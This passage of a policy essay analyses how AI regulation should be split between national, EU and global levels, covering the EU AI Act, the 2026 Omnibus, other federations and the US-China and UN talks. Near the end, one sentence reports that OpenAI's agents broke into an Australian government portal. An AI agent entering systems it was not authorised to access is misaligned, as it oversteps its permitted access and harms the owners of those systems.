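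The emphasis on trade partly reflects the Union's limited powers. The Act's main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the single market. The Union has no general power to prevent catastrophes, so its lawyers had to justify the Act on market grounds even where the safety argument was stronger.

For many of the uses in the 2021 draft, the market argument was also better. The draft treated AI for uses such as hiring, education and medical devices as high-risk and set conditions for selling it. Denmark can protect people who apply for jobs there even if Portugal allows a biased hiring program, as American states can with firing decisions.

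The cost of separate rules could still be large. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000. If compliance costs €6,000 in the first country, and each of the other 26 has its own rules that require repeating a quarter of the work, the total is €45,000, or 26 percent of the system's value instead of about 4 percent. If national rules were nearly identical and required repeating only 2 percent of the work, the total would be about €9,100. The case for a common law therefore depends on how different the national laws would have been. Any estimate of that difference in 2021 was a forecast, since member states had barely begun to write such laws.

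National parliaments raised little opposition. The European Parliament's *COM(2021)0206* lists seven submissions from them, all as contributions rather than reasoned opinions. Two came from the Czech Republic's two chambers and the others from Portugal, Germany, Poland, Italy and France. The Czech Senate's *Opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2021) is listed as a contribution, although its title suggests an objection. Even if all seven had been timely objections, they would have carried only eight votes, ten short of a yellow card. The French Senate's submission reached the European Parliament in April 2023, long after the eight weeks had ended.

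However, the national parliaments reviewed a draft that said almost nothing about frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Under Protocol No 2, the eight-week review starts when national parliaments receive a draft legislative act. They also receive the positions that the European Parliament and the governments later adopt, but these do not start a new review. The chapter on general-purpose models, the part of the Act with the strongest case for central control, therefore never went through the main subsidiarity procedure.

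That case is about harm as well as trade. The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it defines partly by a model's "reach" and by effects that can spread at scale through the products built on it. This is close to a definition of a spillover. For example, strict Polish rules on developers could not protect a Polish hospital from an attack that used a model released in France. More of such a harm falls within the Union than within any single member state, though not all of it does.

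### Who does the work

Van Zeben argues that setting rules, implementing them and enforcing them are separate powers that governments can place at different levels. The AI Act does this, because the Union writes nearly all the rules, but which authority enforces them depends on the product and sometimes on who made it.

| Subject | Who supervises it | How well this fits the three steps |
|---|---|---|
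| General-purpose models | The AI Office, a part of the Commission | Well, although some dangers extend beyond the Union |
| Products that developers build on their own general-purpose models | Mostly the AI Office, since the 2026 Omnibus | Well for faults in the model, less well for local harms |
| Most other AI systems, including hiring and school software | National authorities | Well for enforcement; the common rules depend on savings in the single market |
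| Systems used only for defense or national security | Member states | Well for secrecy, poorly for effects on neighbors |

National authorities have a clear advantage in supervising hiring and school software because they work in the local language, know the country's employment law and can visit the employer. The people at risk are also their voters, which gives them a reason to act. Some harms will still appear in several countries at once. If an authority finds a dangerous system whose problems extend beyond its territory, it must inform the Commission and the other member states. If any of them objects to the restrictions the authority imposes, the Commission decides whether those restrictions are justified.

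The Act also leaves some choices to member states. They may keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and they may set stricter limits on identifying people remotely by their faces. In the terms used for American law, the Act is close to full preemption but sets only a floor for worker protection. That floor suits employment decisions, which step one assigned to the states. Member states also keep most of their criminal law. In 2025, for example, Italy made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes without the victim's consent, punishable by one to five years in prison.

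For general-purpose models, the AI Office can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, restrict the model or remove it from the market. Developers must report serious incidents involving the riskiest models to the office. Having one office do this work avoids repeating expensive work in each member state. At the price assumed in step three, 27 national testing teams would cost $405 million a year and need 810 specialists. Malta's team would cost about $27 per resident, while a single team for the Union would cost about three cents per resident.

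### Whether the Union would choose the right strictness

Moving a decision up to the Union may not correct a rule that is too strict. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the Union resembles the state without developers in step two. The Union has about 5.5 percent of the world's people. If it received that share of a rule's benefits and bore 2 percent of the costs, it would choose a strictness of about 73, compared with 50 for the world as a whole. A single member state with the same ratio of benefits to costs would also choose 73.

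The Union's true share of the costs could be much higher, because Europeans lose when a company withholds a product. Meta, for example, did not license the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models to developers in the Union in 2024, and said European regulation was too unpredictable. If decisions like this raised the share to 5.5 percent, the Union would choose 50. At 10 percent, it would choose about 35, which is too weak.

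CSIS finds that the Union's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current American state law. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can add smaller models. The systemic risks it covers include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as well as mass casualties. This wider coverage is consistent with a government that bears few of the costs, but Europeans may also want more protection than Americans do. The formula cannot distinguish between these explanations.

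The larger territory gives the Union more bargaining power. A developer might give up customers in Estonia to avoid an Estonian rule, but it would lose far more by leaving a market of 450 million people. A single EU rule also prevents the strictest of the 27 countries from setting the rule for the rest. But the Union's size also makes the Commission a target. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The Commission negotiates trade for the whole Union, so it has more to trade away than a national regulator and might soften a decision about an AI model to protect car exports.

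### What the Omnibus moved

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act, and an amended version became law in 2026. The AI Office could already supervise a system, such as a chatbot, built by the developer of its underlying general-purpose model. The Omnibus made the AI Office the main authority for these systems and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union). National authorities remain in charge in some fields, including law enforcement, border control, the courts and financial institutions.

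The Commission argued that one supervisor would apply the rules more consistently and would already understand the model. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in nine countries because of a flaw in its training, the AI Office could investigate once, while nine national authorities would each need the same information from the developer and might order different remedies.

European privacy law further supports the change. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads most cross-border cases. For Meta, Google and several other American companies, that country is Ireland, which has about 1 percent of the Union's people but gets much of the tax and many of the jobs these companies bring to Europe. In the WhatsApp case, the Irish authority proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other national authorities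 objected, and their joint board overruled the Irish authority in 2021. The final fine was €225 million.

Step two predicts this for a host jurisdiction, although one case does not prove that Ireland was protecting an employer. The Irish authority also had far more large cases than its counterparts. The AI Act already avoided the worst of this problem by letting any national authority act against a dangerous system on its own territory, and central supervision reduces the problem further.

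But the new line between EU and national supervision depends on a company's structure rather than on how far a harm reaches. Suppose OpenAI sells a hiring program built on its own model, and a small Dutch company sells a nearly identical program built on the same model. The AI Office would supervise the first and a Dutch authority the second, even if both programs rejected the same applicant in Rotterdam for the same reason. Access to evidence partly justifies this arrangement, because OpenAI controls both the program and the model, and a single supervisor can inspect both.

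A better division would let the Dutch authority investigate what happened to the applicant in either case and leave the AI Office to deal with any fault in the model. This would follow the division of incident reporting in step one. The two bodies would have to cooperate closely, and the Union's record on that is poor. The European Court of Auditors (2024) examined the Commission's AI plans of 2018 and 2021 and concluded that Union and national measures "were not effectively coordinated", partly because the Commission had few tools to coordinate them. The auditors focused mainly on investment and innovation, but supervision needs at least as much coordination.

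The Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. Those duties include reporting serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened, which then notifies the Commission. Until these duties apply, the Union will have a body that could look for patterns across countries, but companies will have no general duty to report incidents involving hiring, school or medical software.

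### National security

The treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A government can buy a targeting system or an intelligence tool without involving the AI Office. The Act still applies to an ordinary commercial model when a defense ministry is among its customers.

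Leaving this task with the member states fits step three in one respect, because they have the intelligence services and classified knowledge, and each may refuse to share them with 26 other governments. It fits step one badly, because if an agent built for one country's security service got into a power company's computers, the damage could spread through a grid that serves several countries. The member states keep the task because of sovereignty rather than the reach of the harm.

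The exception also weakens the AI Office's testing. In the United States, the federal government has both the testers and the nuclear weapons experts. France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons, and the Commission can see French nuclear secrets only if France allows it. To judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a nuclear weapon, the AI Office would need help from France or an agreement with a government outside the Union. Member states could offer such help without giving up control of their own security systems.

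### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for violating them until August 2, 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission cannot yet enforce the duties for some older models.

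By early December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for four months, too short a time to show how strictly it will use them. Its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, better indicates the likely pace. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine under that law, €120 million, in December 2025. At that pace, a case opened on the first day of the new powers would end in August 2028.

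A two-year case may be acceptable for a missing document, but it would be far too slow for a model that can help carry out cyberattacks. The AI Office's ability to obtain a model quickly and demand changes will therefore matter more than its first fine. Outsiders will find this work hard to judge because some of it is confidential. CSIS adds that the Act does not require third-party evaluations, so the AI Office depends more on its own staff and on what developers tell it. The Commission counted about 125 people in the office in 2025, including many who promote the use of AI rather than test models.

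National enforcement has started unevenly too. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, and many missed the deadline. *Governing AI in Federal Systems* (Whittington, Thomas and Clinch, 2026), a report on a workshop of experts from nine countries, describes European federations as having a broad template in the AI Act but limited guidance on applying it when money and staff are short. Germany set up a conference of federal and state digital ministers to improve coordination, but the conference cannot make binding decisions. In a federation, an EU rule can therefore pass through two more levels of government before anyone inspects a product.

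### China, Canada and India

China is not a federation, but its central government often lets local governments try policies first. Wu's *Techno-Federalism* quotes the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann's account of this method, in which local officials develop their own models and national leaders decide which ones to spread. In 2022, Shanghai and Shenzhen both adopted regulations to promote AI. Shenzhen's allowed companies to try out low-risk products before a national standard for them existed.

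This gives China some of the learning that Oates valued in local choice, and the center can stop an experiment that endangers other provinces. China's oversight of chatbots also resembles a division by reach. A company that offers its own generative model to the public needs approval from the national internet regulator, after a provincial office has reviewed its request. A company that only builds an application on an approved model can usually register with the provincial office.

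However, central control does not ensure that the center hears about a problem in time. In January 2020, the mayor of Wuhan admitted that his city had been slow to release information about the new coronavirus, and said he had needed authorization to release it. Local officials who answer to their superiors rather than to residents may also hide a failed experiment. Wu adds that in both China and the United States, technology companies increasingly act as regulators alongside central and local governments, and exploit differences between jurisdictions. Either level of government may therefore control less than the official division of powers assigns to it.

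Canada's courts have come closest to making externality matching a legal test. In 2021, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a national minimum price on carbon emissions. Among other things, it considered whether the provinces could deal with the problem themselves, whether one province's refusal to take part would defeat the effort elsewhere, and whether that refusal would seriously harm people outside the province. A rule against dangerous frontier models could probably meet these conditions, but a rule on how a Manitoba school uses tutoring software almost certainly could not.

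In an earlier Canadian case, from 2011, the Court used the same test to divide authority over a single industry. It rejected a national securities law because most of the law covered the daily regulation of brokers and investments, which belongs to the provinces. But it accepted that Parliament could act against risks to the whole financial system and collect data on them nationally. A similar division for AI would make catastrophic risk a national responsibility and leave ordinary uses to the provinces.

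Parliament has the authority to pass a national AI law but has not done so. A federal bill died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. Quebec already requires companies to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated and to let them present their case to a person who can review it. This kind of rule suits a province because Quebec can use it to protect its own residents. Whittington and colleagues point out that electricity and water for AI are unevenly distributed across Canada, so provinces have to coordinate even where each controls its own supply.

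India's constitution gives the national government power over communications and the states power over police and public order. In February 2026, the national government required online platforms to label AI-generated media and remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order. State police investigate most crimes committed with AI-generated media. This division of work suits deepfakes fairly well, because a platform serves the whole country, while the victim of a fake image usually needs help from officers nearby. It works less well for fraud, where police in the victim's state may have to find a suspect in another state.

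Indian states also compete for data centers. After Google announced a $15 billion project in Andhra Pradesh in October 2025, a minister in neighboring Karnataka criticized the subsidies that helped attract it. Andhra Pradesh's own taxpayers pay for most of those subsidies, so the state has more reason to limit them than to limit the strain on the power grid it shares with the rest of India.

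## Harms that reach beyond every government

When a harm could reach everyone, the method assigns its prevention to a global government, but none exists. Pandemics, the largest cyberattacks and loss of control over AI all raise this problem. The United Nations has 193 member states, but it cannot fine developers or send inspectors into their offices. United Nations University observes that the frameworks of the UN and the G20, a group of major economies, usually guide governments rather than bind them.

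One response is to create the missing global level of oversight. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes a global solution, arguing that externalities can be controlled effectively only if regulatory coordination reaches as far as they do. If that were true, no safeguard against a global harm would work well until nearly every country had agreed to it.

A government that prevents a pandemic protects its own people as well as those of other countries, so it has some reason to act even if nobody else does. A global harm therefore requires a global authority only if countries acting in their own interest, alone or in small groups, would leave too much of the danger in place.

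### Which functions gain from international action

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, start from the view that international cooperation is costly and that many AI issues don't need it. They assessed nine policy areas in the governance of data, computing and models, using four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

- **Cross-border externalities:** harm in one country comes from a system built in another.
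- **Regulatory arbitrage:** companies move to avoid stricter rules.
- **Uneven governance capacity:** some countries can't supervise AI as well as others.
- **Interoperability:** incompatible national standards divide markets or make safety measures less effective.

The middle column of the table gives their results. The last column suggests a reason for each.

| Policy area | Benefit of international action | A possible reason |
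|---|---|---|
| Oversight of companies that rent out computing | Strong | A customer refused in one country can rent computers in another |
| Content provenance (marking where an image or text came from) | Strong | A label is useful abroad only if software there can read it |
| Model evaluations | Strong | Every country that uses a model can use the same test results |
| Incident monitoring | Strong | Reports from many countries reveal a pattern sooner |
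| Risk management protocols | Strong | A developer can follow one safety plan everywhere |
| Data privacy | Lower or mixed | Countries want different rules and can protect their own residents |
| Data provenance (recording where training data came from) | Lower or mixed | Copyright and consent laws differ from country to country |
| Chip distribution | Lower or mixed | Few countries make advanced chips, and they compete over who gets them |
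| Bias mitigation | Lower or mixed | Most victims live where an employer or agency uses the system |

These results mostly agree with the findings from step one that model testing protects people everywhere and that biased hiring mainly hurts applicants in one place. But only the first of the four factors concerns the reach of a harm. A fake image of a student may never leave her town, yet a common labeling format would help her school recognize it. A strong rating therefore means that countries would gain from working together, which could involve a shared file format as easily as a world regulator. For the weaker areas, the Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the partner organizations, recommends national rules or lighter international action.

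Sharing model evaluations could save a lot of money, since separate testing teams for every UN member would cost about $2.9 billion a year at the price assumed in step three. But a country doesn't always have a motive to provide something that benefits the world. A government with good testers gains little from helping a poorer one, unless weak oversight there could endanger its own people.

### How much a country would do alone

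In the formula from step two, a host country with 4% of a rule's benefits and 60% of its costs chose a strictness of only about 6 out of 100. That example made the harm about as large as the cost of preventing all of it. A pandemic could be far worse. Suppose the harm is 100 times as large and the rule costs the same as before. The next step of strictness now prevents harm worth 100(100 − s), so the host country tightens its rule until

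0.04 × 100(100 − s) = 0.6s.

This gives a strictness of about 87. The best level for the world, where 100(100 − s) = s, is about 99.

| Who decides | Share of benefits | Share of costs | Strictness for the original harm | Strictness for a harm 100 times as large | Part of the possible gain lost with the larger harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 100% | 100% | 50 | 99 | 0% |
| Host country | 4% | 60% | 6 | 87 | 1.5% |
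| Host state | 0.5% | 30% | 2 | 63 | 14% |
| Small host country | 0.1% | 30% | less than 1 | 25 | 56% |

A self-interested host country therefore goes most of the way to the best rule, because even 4% of an enormous harm is large. This is strong evidence against the claim that only worldwide coordination can control a worldwide harm. But a small host does much less: a country of eight million people has about 0.1% of the world's population, and if it bore 30% of the cost, it would choose a strictness of only 25.

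Even the host country's strictness of 87 may not be enough. It leaves about 1.7% of the original harm, more than 170 times the roughly 0.01% left at a strictness of 99. The loss from stopping at 87 is a small part of the possible gain only because 87 already prevents more than 98% of the harm. Going from 87 to 99 would still prevent harm worth over seven times the added cost, which is a great deal to give up when the danger could kill most people.

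The calculation also requires officials to believe that the risk is real. If they think the harm is a tenth of its actual size, the host country chooses 40, and if they think it is a hundredth, the country goes back to 6. Better evidence would help, but Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports a warning from the UN's new panel of AI scientists that governments may get conclusive evidence only after they have lost the chance to use it.

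Rivalry can weaken the rule even when officials believe the evidence. Suppose a delay lets a foreign developer take customers and military advantages from the host country. The world may lose little, since one country's loss is partly another's gain, but the host country counts all of its own loss. If this made the host country's losses from the rule ten times as large, it would again choose 40. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, see competition between states as a central barrier to cooperation on AI. An agreement that slowed both rivals equally would remove much of this extra loss, so each could adopt a stricter rule without changing its view of the danger.

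### What one careless country can undo

A country can also remain exposed to other countries' mistakes even if it chooses a good rule. Suppose ten countries each host one developer, and each developer has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. With enough care, a country can cut its developer's annual chance to 0.1%.

| Countries that take care | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | Chance within ten years |
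|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Nine | 1.9% | 17% |
| None | 9.6% | 63% |

If one of the ten countries is careless, the remaining risk nearly doubles, but the other nine still achieve about 90% of the reduction that all ten could achieve together. Each country's care lowers the total risk by roughly 0.9 percentage points, whatever the others do, so the others' care still helps when one country refuses.

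Relocation would make the careless country more dangerous. If three of the other nine developers moved there to escape the stricter rules, the yearly chance would rise from 1.9% to 4.5%. The careful countries would need some way to stop the move or make it unprofitable.

In this example, safety depends on all countries' combined effort, because each country's care removes a separate part of the danger. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that some public goods depend instead on the weakest participant, and others on the strongest. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest, because an outbreak in any country could have brought the disease back everywhere. Deflecting an asteroid would depend on the strongest, since one successful mission would save everyone.

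Publishing dangerous model weights is close to the smallpox case. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is 5% if any country lets a developer publish a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and 0.5% if none does. If nine countries forbid publication and the tenth allows it, the chance stays at 5%, and the nine have restricted their developers without lowering the risk. Theft is similar when several countries store copies of the same model, because a thief needs only the least secure copy.

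A vaccine or a fix for a software flaw is more like the asteroid mission. Suppose a fast vaccine program costs $10 billion and its benefits are spread evenly across the world's population. A country with 4% of the people would pay for the whole program if the benefits exceeded $250 billion worldwide. The remaining problem is distribution, since a country that develops a vaccine may serve its own people first. Model tests are also in this category if the testers publish results that other governments trust.

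| Safety depends on | AI example | What cooperation has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Accidents at several developers | Get the main hosts to do more than they would alone |
| The weakest participant | Publication of dangerous weights | Include every country that could produce such a model |
| The strongest participant | Vaccines, software fixes, model tests | Share what one country has already produced |

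The case for a global body is therefore strongest when the outcome depends on the weakest participant. The body's job is also hardest in these cases, because the countries it most needs may be the least willing to join. A country that lacks inspectors may welcome money and training, but one that wants a weapon will not. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, although nearly every other state was still a member.

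For now, few countries can produce the most dangerous models. LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, reports that the United States, Western Europe and China had made 101 of the 109 most important machine learning models. An agreement among a handful of governments could therefore cover almost every country able to produce the most dangerous models, even where one defector would ruin it. That will change if the cost of training a dangerous model falls enough for dozens of countries to afford it.

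### Substitutes for a global government

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses earlier international regimes to identify the advantages and disadvantages of one central AI organization. A central body would be more efficient and carry more political weight, but could also be slow and brittle. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) predicts several overlapping institutions instead. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) favors a network on the grounds that nothing else can keep up with AI development.

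The table compares four arrangements that need no world government.

| Arrangement | Who has to agree | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among host countries | A few governments | Covers most frontier developers | Members have to detect cheating by rivals |
| Certification tied to market access | Several large markets | Gives outsiders a reason to comply | Weak against free downloads and closed economies |
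| Shared technical standards | Experts, companies and governments | Cheap, and useful even between rivals | No penalty for ignoring them |
| National rules with effects abroad | One large country or the EU | Fast | People elsewhere have no vote |

**An agreement among host countries** suits accidents at developers, where most of the gain comes from the main hosts taking part. Two governments can also watch each other far more easily than 193 can. They still need a way to check compliance, and many proposals rely on tracking computing power, because training a frontier model takes large data centers that are hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency, similar to the agency that inspects nuclear sites, to monitor national rules and bring them closer together. The Centre for Future Generations suggests a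 registry in which owners of large computing clusters would report who uses them, for what purpose, and whether ownership has changed.

Inspections can deter cheating without catching every violation. If secretly breaking an agreement would bring a country $20 billion, and being caught would cost it $50 billion in lost trade, cheating would lose money on average once the chance of detection exceeded 40%. The chance would have to be much higher if the country thought cheating would give it a decisive military lead. Inspections also carry a risk, since a rival's inspectors could learn how a developer builds its models.

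*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country's oversight meets a common standard, and members could then refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries. Each government would keep its own regulator and decide how to meet the standard, so this would preserve more self-government than a global agency that supervises developers directly.

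Aviation already works somewhat like this. In 2021, the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's oversight fell short of international standards and stopped Mexican airlines from adding new routes to the United States. Mexico changed its law, hired more inspectors, and regained its rating in 2023. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and every UN member eventually joined. The treaty also paid poorer countries to comply, so trade restrictions weren't the only reason countries joined.

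Certification is harder to enforce for AI than for aviation because a plane has to land somewhere, while anyone can copy model weights over the internet. A country that lost its certificate could still let a developer publish a dangerous model for free. Control over market access gives certifying countries some power over companies that want paying customers, but very little over a government or developer that doesn't need paying customers.

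Chips are easier to stop at a border, so Belfield would add a Secure Chips Agreement, which would bar countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. But cutting off a country encourages it to make its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China had ordered few of the chips it could still buy while it tried to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, chip controls could support an agreement for some years, but negotiators shouldn't count on them permanently. This may be one reason Dennis and colleagues found lower or mixed benefits from international action on chips.

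**Shared technical standards.** Governments that distrust each other can still agree on what to measure. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends common risk categories modeled on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which rates nuclear events from one to seven. With a similar scale for AI, a Brazilian official would know how serious a warning from Japan was without learning Japanese regulatory law.

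*Position* (2026) argues for common protocols that let software in different countries read the same description of an AI system's risks. Regulators could then avoid repeating assessments just to get the information in their own format. But a standard that takes a large legal team to follow could exclude small companies and firms from poorer countries, so the paper also calls for open standards and cheap ways to implement them.

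Standards alone can't constrain a government that chooses to ignore them. They are more useful as the basis for certification or an agreement, since two countries can't promise to stay below a danger level that they measure differently. Whoever writes the standards also gains influence. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) warns that countries skilled at getting others to recognize their rules could turn regulatory alignment into a form of soft power.

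The government of a large market can make rules that affect companies abroad without waiting for other governments. The EU's AI Act binds American developers that want European customers, and the United States can limit what Chinese companies do by controlling access to chips. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the restrictions.

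Frazier's point about consent is stronger here than inside the United States. A person in Ohio can't vote in California but can vote for Congress, while a person in Kenya can't vote for Congress or the European Parliament. A country can also present a rule that protects its industry as a safety measure. Lancieri's *AI regulation* examines how countries and companies can use regulation strategically to protect their own interests. Still, if the danger is serious and talks have stalled, a rule imposed by one large market may protect the person in Kenya better than no rule.

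These arrangements work best together. Standards define what host countries should promise, inspections show whether they have kept those promises, and market access gives other countries a reason to follow. None of them reliably stops a capable government that is willing to give up trade.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that countries will agree on anything meaningful in advance. He argues that national interests work against an agreement and that the timing problems are insurmountable, so people working on international governance should mostly prepare for the period after countries deploy transformative AI. His advice suits cyberattacks, where a shared response can limit the damage while an attack is still spreading. It is much less reassuring for loss of control, since there may be nothing left to negotiate afterward. Preparing a response and seeking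 an agreement are both very small burdens compared with either harm, so governments can do both.

### The case for self-government

A global authority strong enough to stop a dangerous training run could also abuse that power, and people could not escape it by moving to another country. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred a federation of free states to a single world monarchy because he expected the monarchy to become a soulless despotism.

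There is no obviously fair way to choose the leaders of a global oversight body. In the UN General Assembly, each country has one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. If votes were allocated by population, China and India would together hold over a third of them. Allocating votes by AI spending would let the countries creating most of the danger dominate the body meant to restrain them.

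The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists further drawbacks of international coordination. Coordination limits national sovereignty, reduces experimentation with different rules and can require long negotiations between countries with different values. It can also make rules harder to adapt to local conditions. LaForge worries that rich countries will impose their approach on poorer ones, which had little part in creating the technology.

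A global body could make the same mistake everywhere. In the ten-country example, suppose it chose one safety method for all ten developers, and the method had a 10% chance of not working at all. The average yearly risk would be about 1.9%. It would be almost the same if each country chose its own method with the same independent chance of failure. But if the single method failed, the yearly risk would return to 9.6% for all ten countries. With separate methods, the countries might notice that some developers were having more near misses than others, and copy the methods that worked better.

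The strongest reply is that people exposed to foreign AI do not govern themselves now. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* mentions that OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government portal, and Australians cannot vote where the company is based. When a harm crosses every border, letting each country set its own rules leaves a few countries deciding for the rest.

Pope John XXIII addressed this problem in *Pacem in Terris* (1963), written shortly after the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that individual states could no longer secure the common good of humanity and called for a public authority with worldwide reach. He wanted countries to establish it by agreement, not by force. Following the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, he would have limited it to problems too large for states, and it would not have replaced their governments.

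For frontier AI, this supports only a few global tasks. A common minimum rule on publishing the most dangerous weights would qualify, because the weakest participant determines the outcome for everyone, but a global rule on how schools use tutoring software would not. Under subsidiarity, supporters of a new global body would have to show not only that a harm is global, but also that an agreement among host countries, with certification for the rest, would leave too much danger in place.

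### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China are the host countries whose agreement would matter most. Their plan for formal talks dates to President Trump's visit to China in May 2026 (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). In September, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

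According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This would be useful even if they remained rivals. A better test for pathogen risk protects Americans when a Chinese laboratory uses it, and either country can explain the test without revealing how it trains its models.

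Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. The same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (News, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). Veja reported that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel. On November 20, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed never to let AI launch a major military operation without human involvement.

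The promise about military decisions is worth having, but it doesn't limit how companies in either country train, test or publish models. The incident channel would do little to prevent a cyberattack, though it could help contain one that was already spreading if the government where the attack started noticed it and was willing to admit it.

Tsinghua CISS, a research center in Beijing, warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue. The new American chip restrictions, announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting, are an example of that competition. CISS also complains that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

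### The UN process

The UN has much wider membership and even less power over developers. It has created an AI scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. The panel published its preliminary report on July 1, 2026, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva that month. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* describes the Dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing lessons. According to Mila, a Canadian AI institute, the panel's next annual report will inform the Dialogue's second meeting, in New York in May 2027.

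The panel does work that one strong group can do for every country. A country without its own AI scientists can read the panel's report for free, and may trust it more than one from Washington or Beijing. This helps with the problem in the vast-harm calculation, where a country that doubts the danger chooses a much weaker rule.

In Goldberg's podcast interview *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026, up from nearly 50 the year before. Gill wanted cooperation to make national approaches stronger and more compatible without imposing a single model, which is closer to shared standards than to a global regulator.

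At a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that he wants member states to establish the framework by next year, with independent oversight. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he also supports comparable assessments, shared lessons from serious incidents and more help for countries that want to test AI in local conditions. These measures overlap with several areas that Dennis and colleagues rated highly.

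The summit also produced a more forceful proposal. French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and that accepting its principles should be a condition for market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. This resembles the certification that Trager and colleagues proposed, although signing principles is much easier than passing an inspection. The condition would have little effect unless it applied to a large market, and France would need the rest of the European Union to provide one.

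Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to start the talks. The United States, which hosts most of the leading developers, has already said it will not accept global regulation.
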